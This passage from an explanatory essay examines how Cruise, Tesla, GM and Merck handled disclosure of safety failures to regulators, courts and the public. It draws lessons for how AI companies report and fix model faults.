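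The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed Cruise's response from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors, in a report that Cruise (2024) released the following January. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and had some idea of what had happened, but the firm found no conclusive evidence that managers knew about the dragging that night. Managers were mostly watching the news, and one executive wrote, "We are under siege." The fire department had announced, without mentioning the Nissan, that rescuers found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, and early articles blamed Cruise.

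Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan hit the woman first. Staff played reporters a slowed-down version that ended before the Cruise car dragged her. At 12:16 a.m., before they knew it was misleading, they drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in a 77-member internal chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. A complete 45-second video from nine cameras reached the channel at 6:28.

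Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting what Cruise had told the public. One participant recalled that they decided Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. Another employee reported that they were leaning towards sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published versions of it.

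### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise had promised briefings to several public bodies that day. They included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety nationally, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

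| Audience | What Cruise said about the dragging on October 3 | Access to the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Nothing | None |
| Mayor's office | Nothing | Showing on October 3, with connection problems |
| NHTSA | Nothing | Interrupted showing on October 3, then a copy that afternoon |
| DMV | Nothing explicit | Disputed showing on October 3, then a copy on October 13 |
| CPUC | Nothing | Copy on October 19 |
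| City transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed it when they asked | Clear showing on October 3 |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, identified the car's second movement as the "biggest issue", according to a colleague's notes. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. He paused it after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. None of the six Cruise employees present told the regulators what they had missed. Afterwards, the team marked the question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in its notes.

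At the DMV meeting an hour later, all but one of the Cruise participants remembered Wood showing the full video. DMV officials said that the version they saw ended when the car first stopped, and a forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which version was shown. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had come out of the meeting relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are accurate, at least one person in the room understood that the DMV had not learned of the dragging from the video.

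People who could see the video properly noticed the car's second movement. City officials watched it as many as six times that afternoon and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise staff said it had. A Cruise employee who was also seeing the video for the first time described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and connection problems cannot explain that. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day. Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, but his supervisor had told a colleague after the NHTSA meeting that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody added the dragging. The paralegal repeated the same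 account in the 10-day report. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report on November 3, after GM urged it to do so.

### Why Cruise's staff left out the dragging

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting the press coverage and kept this focus in their meetings with officials. The firm also blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. One executive complained that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". When NHTSA decided to open an investigation, Cruise staff drafted talking points that called such inquiries punitive and "reputationally harmful".

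Cruise's worry about its reputation began with a legitimate complaint that the first news stories had left out the Nissan. But once its leaders knew about the dragging, the same worry gave them a reason to keep quiet, because a correction would have brought more bad press. The communications chief argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, and Cruise chose not to answer. Forbes published the story the next day, so the company's silence had delayed the news by three days.

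Staff also seem to have been thinking about lawsuits. They began several internal messages with "ACP", apparently short for attorney-client privilege, including one in which an employee asked whether the woman was under the car as it moved. Staff also raised legal concerns when the DMV requested a longer video on October 10. Still, the first-night messages that Quinn Emanuel quoted are overwhelmingly about headlines.

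The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on October 3 and showed it to city officials two hours later, which would have made little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. The DMV in fact learned of it from another agency. Under the decision rule described earlier, Cruise could gain almost nothing from staying silent, because the chance of exposure was close to 1 by that afternoon. The rule assumes that someone weighs the whole choice, but at Cruise different people briefed different agencies, and nobody checked afterwards what each agency had understood.

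The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on behalf of Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. Cruise's layoffs also hampered the investigation. The firm did not learn until after the December cuts that two remote assistance workers had described seeing the crash, and neither gave an interview. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw.

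Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent looks weaker in light of the later criminal case. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two conclusions may be compatible, because the charge concerned the written report, while Cruise's summary of the firm's findings described the lack of proven intent only in relation to the oral briefings. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial. Still, Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found, which matters to anyone relying on the firm's account.

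### What silence cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November, and a month later the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). GM later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

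The fines were small by comparison, with the two federal fines totaling $2 million. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the case if the company breaks its terms within three years. In the CPUC's case, Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024).

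Prompt disclosure would have brought more bad headlines, and Cruise would probably still have had to recall the cars to fix the software. The DMV might have suspended the permits anyway, because it cited the car's dangerous behavior as well as Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. GM also had commercial reasons to reconsider an expensive business, so Cruise's silence does not account for all of GM's losses.

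Cruise could have made a reasonable case on October 3. Another driver had caused the first collision, and this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. By midday, its engineers had worked out what the car did, and the company later developed an update that would have kept the car still. A full account that afternoon would have avoided the false-report charge and probably both federal fines. It would also have given the company more credibility when it asked for its permits back. The main drawback would have been another round of news coverage, which Cruise went through anyway.

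Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its investigation and for sharing some privileged documents. Publication was only partly voluntary, because a California Public Utilities Commission judge had already ordered the company to file the report by January 30. Cruise released it five days before that deadline. Each page was still marked as protected by attorney-client privilege.

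The main technical lesson for other robotaxi developers is that a car should not move after a collision until it has ruled out that a person is underneath it. The report is just as useful on how to brief a regulator. A company should put one senior person in charge, state the worst fact in words, and check that officials have understood it.

### How a family recovered Tesla's crash data

Regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road within a day, but the family of Naibel Benavides Leon had to pursue Tesla through police inquiries and discovery. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to stay in control. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that McGee bent to look for a dropped phone and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Benavides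 Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file of video and other data. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla later told the plaintiffs it did not have this data.

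The police did not get the Autopilot data either. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) is openly hostile to Tesla, but it quotes the trial transcripts. The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, David Riso, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer told him a letter would do and dictated what to put in it. Tesla then sent call logs and an owner's manual, but not the data.

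In June 2019 Riso took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

By 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing for trial without the snapshot. That summer, in a last attempt to find it, they recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides agreed on terms for him to access the data. In October he opened a forensic copy and within minutes found data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

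The copy also gave the plaintiffs the file's name and its location on Tesla's servers, so they could demand that specific file. Electrek reports that Tesla produced it in May 2025, when the company faced a hearing on possible penalties. Electrek describes Tesla's copy as untouched in the meantime, but Thadani and Siddiqui cite a Tesla software manager's testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted it from the central database.

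The plaintiffs sought penalties under Rule 37, which covers failures in discovery. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida addressed their request in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*. Thadani and Siddiqui report that she did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she made the company repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but argued that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it helped the defence by showing that McGee had time to react.

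That argument has some force, and Bloom's finding should carry more weight than Electrek's headline. But the argument does not explain why Tesla couldn't find the file until outsiders had found its name. Tesla fared worse in a separate Florida death case, where a state judge ruled in October 2025 that the company had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders from 2023, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of crash and testing records days before the hearing.

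### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Before the trial, no litigated case had produced a significant finding of liability against Tesla over Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

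Nobody can say how much of the award reflects the missing data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly, and Tesla focused on it in its motion for a new trial while calling it an "irrelevant issue". But jurors also heard about Elon Musk's public promises for Autopilot, which could have angered them even if there had been no dispute over evidence.

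Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The plaintiffs refused a confidential offer because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had treated them.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. In July the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would impose a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard.

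Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI over chatbot safety the month before, also sided with Tesla, joined by Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the verdict stands, the states want punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory award of $42.6 million, or about $128 million. Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total, nearly three times the settlement it turned down.

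### What the Miami trial made public

Tesla had won two earlier trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases before they reached a jury. The Miami trial transcripts gave outsiders a detailed record of how Tesla handles crash data and defends itself, which the settlements had not. They show how a car uploads its crash snapshot and deletes the local copy, so future plaintiffs' lawyers can see exactly what to ask for.

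A reconstruction played for the jury showed that the system detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, the car would have covered those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The car still planned a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. An engineer testifying for the plaintiffs found no record of an alert telling McGee to take over, although the system could issue one.

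He also found that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", yet Autopilot had stayed on. The National Transportation Safety Board had already urged Tesla to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla could answer that an attentive driver would have seen the end of the road well before the car's cameras detected the SUV. The finding about the map data is probably more useful to other developers, because it shows that a system can have the information it needs to refuse a task and still continue.

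A shareholder suit filed in Texas that August cited the verdict in accusing Tesla of misleading investors about its self-driving technology. Families in future crashes may find it harder to recover evidence the same way. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening control over crash data, and that he could not extract it if the same accident happened today.

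## General Motors' ignition switch and what studies of car recalls show

A jury saw Tesla's crash data because an expert for the victims examined the car's computers. In 2013, an expert for another family exposed a defect in GM's ignition switches by comparing two of them. GM had spent years investigating airbag failures in its small cars without making that comparison, while its lawyers settled crash claims one at a time. GM first recalled cars for the defect in February 2014.

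### A switch that turned off the airbags

GM first used the switch in the Saturn Ion, launched in 2002, and then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A spring and plunger inside the switch were meant to hold the key in the "Run" position, but in the supplier's early tests the key turned too easily. Fixing this risked delay, higher costs and new electrical problems. The engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. GM admitted this and much of what followed in an agreement included in the *Verified Complaint* (2015) from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York.

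A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key to "Accessory" while the car was moving. This cut the engine, power steering and power brakes, which could cause a crash, and it also disabled the airbags. GM had designed the airbags to switch off with the ignition so that they would not injure people in parked cars, according to Weinstein and Wild in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*.

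Customers, test drivers and motoring journalists soon reported stalls. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch the car off. GM publicly acknowledged that this could happen in rare cases, but told a newspaper that it did not consider the problem a safety issue.

GM's engineers had classed the fault as a problem of "customer convenience". They wrongly believed that drivers could still steer a stalled car, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told senators that the engineers who studied the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail. GM later admitted that some employees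 had known since 2001 that cutting the power would disable the airbags.

The label mattered because it allowed GM to consider cost. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) reports that GM staff told Valukas's team both that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and that "cost is everything". In March 2005 GM closed its first engineering inquiry because no repair offered "an acceptable business case". It later rejected a redesigned key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager had argued for a repair regardless of cost, because a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous, but his colleagues overruled him.

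### A new part with an old number

In February 2005 GM warned its dealers, but not its customers, that the engine could stall, and suggested that drivers remove unnecessary items from their key rings (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). That December GM replaced the warning with a service bulletin that offered an insert for the key. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid the attention of NHTSA, the national car-safety regulator. As a result, dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the insert over the next nine years.

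In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new switch with a longer plunger that held the key more firmly. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without dismantling them. New cars had a sound switch, but GM did nothing about the cars already on the road.

The unchanged part number misled GM's investigators for years. They saw that airbags failed far more often in early Cobalts than in those from the 2008 model year on, but the records showed the same switch in both. When an investigator asked DeGiorgio in early 2012 about changes that might explain the difference, he denied making any that mattered.

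Outsiders had already connected the switch to the airbags. In a February 2007 report on a Cobalt crash that had killed two teenagers, a Wisconsin police officer wrote that the key seemed to have been in the Accessory position, which had stopped the airbags from deploying. Researchers at Indiana University proposed the same explanation that April. A GM lawyer forwarded their study to the company's product investigators in July 2012.

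### What GM's lawyers learned from separate claims

GM's lawyers dealt with the crashes mainly as individual claims. According to *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (Furman, 2015), the company identified 22 incidents between July 2005 and September 2012 in which airbags failed and the key was in the Accessory position. For three of the Cobalt crashes, the law firm King & Spalding wrote GM a letter covering the engineers' findings, state law, the likely result of a trial, and personal traits that might make a jury sympathetic to the victim.

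In November 2010 the firm assessed a crash in Tennessee that had killed a 25-year-old nursing student. GM's engineers suspected an electrical "bounce" in the ignition switch but could not reproduce it. The firm recommended a settlement, partly because punitive damages were a real possibility. In July 2011 it gave similar advice about another crash. GM settled both claims confidentially before anyone filed a lawsuit.

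The warnings about punitive damages in these letters were also warnings about public safety. But the people who received the letters were deciding how much to pay one family, and a settlement removed the risk of punitive damages in that case without fixing any cars.

The lawyers did notice a pattern, and on July 27, 2011, they took the unusual step of calling a meeting with GM's product investigators. An engineer showed photographs of three serious crashes and pointed out that in many such cases the key had been in Accessory or Off. The investigator who took on the problem had made little progress by March 2012, when the lawyers called another meeting. Two weeks later, engineers at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and sent someone to a tackle shop for fishing scales to measure the force. By late May they had confirmed with better equipment that most of the older switches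 took too little force to turn.

Three vice-presidents decided on recalls, and they normally considered a case only after product investigators had taken it through several committees. In this case the investigators did not start that process. When a newly hired lawyer asked in July 2012 why GM had not recalled the Cobalt, colleagues replied that engineers were still looking for a solution. The lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

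Valukas found in his report that GM's most senior executives, including its chief executive, Mary Barra, had known little about the defect, Insurance Journal reported. But he faulted the legal department for failing to identify trends, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers. Staff also told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing.

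Judging claims separately can also make exposure look less likely than it is. Suppose each of the 22 incidents had an independent 5% chance of revealing the defect. A lawyer looking at one claim would see a risk far below the 40% at which disclosure became cheaper in the decision rule described earlier. The chance that at least one would reveal it is much higher:

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The 5% is invented, but almost any small risk becomes substantial when a company takes it often enough.

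### GM's advice on what not to write

In 2008 GM gave employees a presentation on how to write about possible safety problems. It warned that the word "defect" "can be regarded as a legal admission", according to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use*. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reported that GM told employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "potential safety implications" instead of "safety". The discouraged words also included "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "Kevorkianesque".

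GM had good reason to fear its own documents. In 1973, GM engineer Edward Ivey estimated that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Jennings and Trautman describe how plaintiffs later built their cases around his memo and a 1981 note by a GM lawyer. The lawyer had called Ivey's documents potentially among the most damaging GM could ever have to produce. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, which courts later cut to about $1.2 billion.

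Some of the 2008 advice was sensible. CNNMoney (2014) quoted the presentation's example of a good report, which gave the number of seconds a set of windshield wipers ran before stopping. That is more useful to an engineer than "unbelievable engineering screw-up", another phrase the presentation discouraged. But US law requires a recall for a "defect" related to "safety", so GM was discouraging staff from using the two words that would have alerted colleagues to a legal duty.

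Some employees went further and took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage from Valukas's report in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The 2008 training came too late to explain why engineers misjudged the switch in 2004 and 2005, but it may have made the mistake harder to correct, because later investigators depended on written records.

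### How the Melton family's expert found the change

Brooke Melton, 29, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia. Another vehicle had hit the side of her car, so the front airbags were not at issue. Her family alleged that the switch had cut the engine and the power steering with it. Nine days before the crash, GM had recalled Cobalts over a different steering fault and accepted that a loss of power steering was by itself a safety defect. That made it hard for GM to defend treating the ignition switch as just an inconvenience.

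The family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, found the 2005 bulletin and used discovery to ask for records of related crashes and complaints. In January 2013 GM replied that it had found no documents on lawsuits or other claims resulting from the alleged defect. The judge told GM to give more specific answers, and in June the family asked for penalties over GM's handling of discovery.

By then, an expert working for the family had taken apart the switch from Melton's car and one from a later Cobalt and found that the later plunger was longer. At a deposition on April 29, 2013, Cooper showed DeGiorgio X-ray photographs of the two parts, but DeGiorgio still denied under oath that he knew of a change. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference. GM and its outside lawyers called the news a "bombshell". At a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in June 2014, the chairman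 said GM had failed to make this simple comparison in more than seven years of investigations (*The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

GM could have started the recall process that week. Instead, its safety lawyer hired an outside expert in connection with the Melton lawsuit, and GM's investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert finished. In June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag failed to deploy. The expert confirmed the difference by July. Nothing in GM's admissions shows that it hired the expert to keep the findings privileged, but the expert's work for the lawsuit delayed the safety investigation.

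In July, King & Spalding told GM that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective. It warned that Cooper could argue that the company "essentially has done nothing" about a defect it had known of for nine years. GM settled for $5 million before the judge ruled on penalties and before Cooper could question another engineer. GM still did not move the matter into its formal recall process until late October, when the supplier produced DeGiorgio's sign-off on the change.

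The remedial-measures rule would have given GM little help at a federal trial, because GM changed the switch in 2006, four years before Melton's crash. Recalling the older cars in 2006 would have exposed GM to claims from earlier crashes. But by keeping quiet, GM gave every later victim evidence that it knew how to make a safer switch.

### What GM had to tell its regulator

A US carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and that notice begins a recall. Congress added to these duties in the TREAD Act of 2000, passed after a series of deaths involving Firestone tires. Under the early-warning rules that followed, carmakers regularly send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they believe a defect caused them.

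These reports gave the regulator a chance to spot the problem before GM admitted it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, argued that GM's early-warning reports revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004, and criticised Valukas for ignoring those reports. In spring 2007 NHTSA asked GM about the high number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions, but did not open an investigation. Early-warning data can show a problem without showing its cause, and here both the company and the regulator failed to follow it up.

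By spring 2012 GM staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, but the company didn't report the defect until about 20 months later. Staff wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation before they faced the regulator, NHTSA, and the public. In November 2013 GM told NHTSA that it decided on recalls an average of 13 days after cases entered its formal process. The switch case had entered that process two days earlier, and GM took 87 days to decide on it.

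### Recalls, deaths and penalties

On February 7, 2014, GM recalled about 619,000 cars but left out the Ion and other models with the same switch. After heavy press criticism, it added 748,024 vehicles on February 25, according to NHTSA (2014). By late March the US total was about 2.19 million, and Bloomberg (2015) later put the overall total at 2.59 million.

According to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015), GM acknowledged 15 deaths in its agreement with prosecutors, while its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The fund required less proof than a court would, so accepting a claim did not prove that the switch had caused the death. GM's figure of 15 is probably too low, since it covers only airbag failures and leaves out crashes like Melton's. The fund paid close to $600 million, and a judge later let GM tell a jury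 about it to argue against punitive damages, according to the law firm Steptoe.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million in May 2014 for reporting the defect late. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop two criminal charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. They had charged GM under general laws against fraud and concealing facts from the government because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect. They charged no individuals. GM also promised never to contradict the admitted facts in any lawsuit, so later plaintiffs did not have to prove them.

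GM's reputation suffered less with car buyers than with Congress. Michigan Public (2015) reported that GM's US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, although the company also offered discounts while the recalls were in the news.

Valukas's report is one of the fullest public analyses of a corporate safety failure. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. GM gave the report to NHTSA, which published it. But the team conducted the interviews confidentially and made no transcripts, so readers have to trust its summaries. Valukas also led a law firm that already worked for GM, and he represented the company in its agreement with prosecutors the following year.

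That conflict matters most for his main conclusion, that GM's failures came from incompetence and neglect, with no cover-up. Cooper said that documents from the Melton case contradicted that conclusion, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*. Incompetence explains much of what happened before 2012, since engineers hiding a known cause would probably not have needed to measure it with fish scales. But it does not explain why a manager removed the word "stall" from the bulletin. GM also admitted that after spring 2012 it carried out a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA.

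The lawyers' part in that scheme is less clear. People suing GM asked a federal court for King & Spalding's files, arguing that GM had used settlements to hide the defect. Judge Furman accepted that GM had probably committed a crime or fraud, but refused the request because he found no evidence that the firm's advice was meant to further it. Confidential settlements can therefore help hide a danger even if the lawyers who recommend them intend only to resolve a claim.

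### Do carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls?

GM's history raises the question of whether companies learn more when they choose to act or when someone forces them. A regulator's order might push a complacent company to investigate thoroughly, or it might make managers defensive and lead them to do the minimum. Haunschild and Rhee (2004) tested both ideas on US car recalls in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, counting a fall in later compelled recalls as a sign of learning. They found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from compelled ones, and attributed this partly to shallower learning after compelled recalls.

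This supports giving companies the chance to come forward on their own, but it is not strong evidence against compelling them. Nobody assigned recalls to the two groups at random, so well-run carmakers may both volunteer more recalls and build better cars. Recalls classed as voluntary can also be made under pressure. NHTSA did not order GM's 2014 recall, so it would count as voluntary even though a lawsuit had left the company little choice.

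Recall counts are also an awkward measure of learning. GM's long silence about the switch would have made the company look safer than it was, and in 2014, when it started looking harder for defects, it recalled more than 30 million vehicles. At a U.S. Senate hearing that July, one senator called the record number of recalls "a good sign". Judging AI companies by how many incidents they report would have the same problem.

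*The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that well-regarded carmakers suffered a larger market penalty after a recall. A good reputation might protect a company because buyers are slow to change their minds, or hurt it because a defect violates their higher expectations. The result does not separate the effect of admitting a defect from the effect of having one, and it describes buyers who can compare many similar cars. Share-price studies measure the reactions of investors rather than buyers.

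Even so, the finding implies that an AI company that advertises its safety may lose more than a rival over the same failure. That could tempt the company to say less. Rhee's study of car recalls, *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* (2009), offers some reassurance. It found that companies with either strong or weak reputations for quality did better at reducing defects than those in the middle, perhaps because they had more to protect or repair.

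Press attention also seems to influence carmakers. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for serious faults but not involuntary ones. This is consistent with GM's expansion of its recall in February 2014, after journalists criticised how few models it covered.

### How a software model differs from a recalled car

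An AI company can replace a model that runs on its own servers overnight, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. GM wanted to have spare parts ready before announcing a defect, but that would be a poor reason for such a company to delay an announcement. Models that people can download are more like cars already on the road. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make users install it and often does not know who they are.

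A fast repair can also make the original fault harder for outsiders to study. Melton's expert could compare two switches because the faulty ones were still in people's cars. Once a developer withdraws a hosted model, outsiders cannot test it unless the company has kept a copy and gives them access. If a developer changes a model without changing its name, someone investigating a harmful conversation may unknowingly test a different version. DeGiorgio's unchanged part number caused the same confusion.

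A fix to an AI model is also harder to verify than a fix to an ignition switch. GM's engineers could measure the force needed to turn a key and compare it with a specification. A chatbot's dangerous answer may depend on hundreds of earlier messages, and retraining can introduce other faults. To test a fix, a developer would have to recreate the original conditions many times with both the old and new models, which requires a copy of the old model and records of what happened.

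Recall law can apply to software. In 2023, Cruise recalled 950 robotaxis over a fault it could fix with an update, and the recall created a public record of the problem. A chatbot company that quietly replaces a faulty model usually leaves no such record, so other developers may never know to look for the fault.

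## Merck's Vioxx and what the lawsuits made public

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a clinical trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of users and their families sued. Merck took the early cases to trial, whereas GM settled some of its ignition-switch claims before anyone filed a lawsuit. The Vioxx trials made internal documents public, and medical researchers used those documents to work out what Merck had known. Most of this happened after the drug was withdrawn, too late to protect the people who had been taking it.

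### From the first heart attacks to the withdrawal

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain with less harm to the stomach than older drugs. VIGOR, a trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, compared it with one of those older drugs, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The article gave the heart attacks only as percentages. *Expression of Concern* (2005), by three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later showed that these percentages corresponded to 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

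VIGOR had no group taking a placebo, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, since naproxen, like aspirin, can make blood less likely to clot. The Vioxx count later rose to 20, against 4 in a naproxen group of about the same size. For Merck's explanation to account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent

1 − 4/20 = 80%

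of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few cases, though, the true gap could have been much smaller. At the bottom of the editors' 95% confidence interval, a ratio of 1.68 to 1, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40%.

Merck added the VIGOR results to the drug's label in April 2002 and kept selling it. Sales reached $2.3 billion in 2003, according to *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a news story reposted by the law firm Terrell Hogan. The next large trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon growths. It compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could no longer explain a difference. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 of those on placebo. The trial's safety board, outside experts who watch the results as they come in, reported the risk. The trial led Merck to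 announce the withdrawal on September 30, 2004, before any Vioxx lawsuit had reached a jury.

### Why Merck fought the cases one by one

Merck's shares fell by about 27% that day, cutting the company's market value by roughly $27 billion. Investors were accounting for the loss of a best-selling drug as well as for lawsuits and bad publicity, so reputational damage explains only part of the fall.

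Merck chose to defend each case separately, and the statistics help explain why. Heart attacks are common, and a plaintiff had to show that Vioxx had more likely than not caused a particular one. In APPROVe, patients on Vioxx had about 1.92 times the risk of those on placebo. If that ratio applied equally to every user, the chance that Vioxx had caused any one user's heart attack was

(1.92 − 1) / 1.92 ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

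That is just short of the 50% a plaintiff has to pass. It is an average, so a healthy person who had taken the drug for two years might have a much better case than a heavy smoker with a history of heart disease. Separate trials let Merck's lawyers concentrate on each plaintiff's other risk factors, and showed people who had not yet sued that a claim would be slow and expensive.

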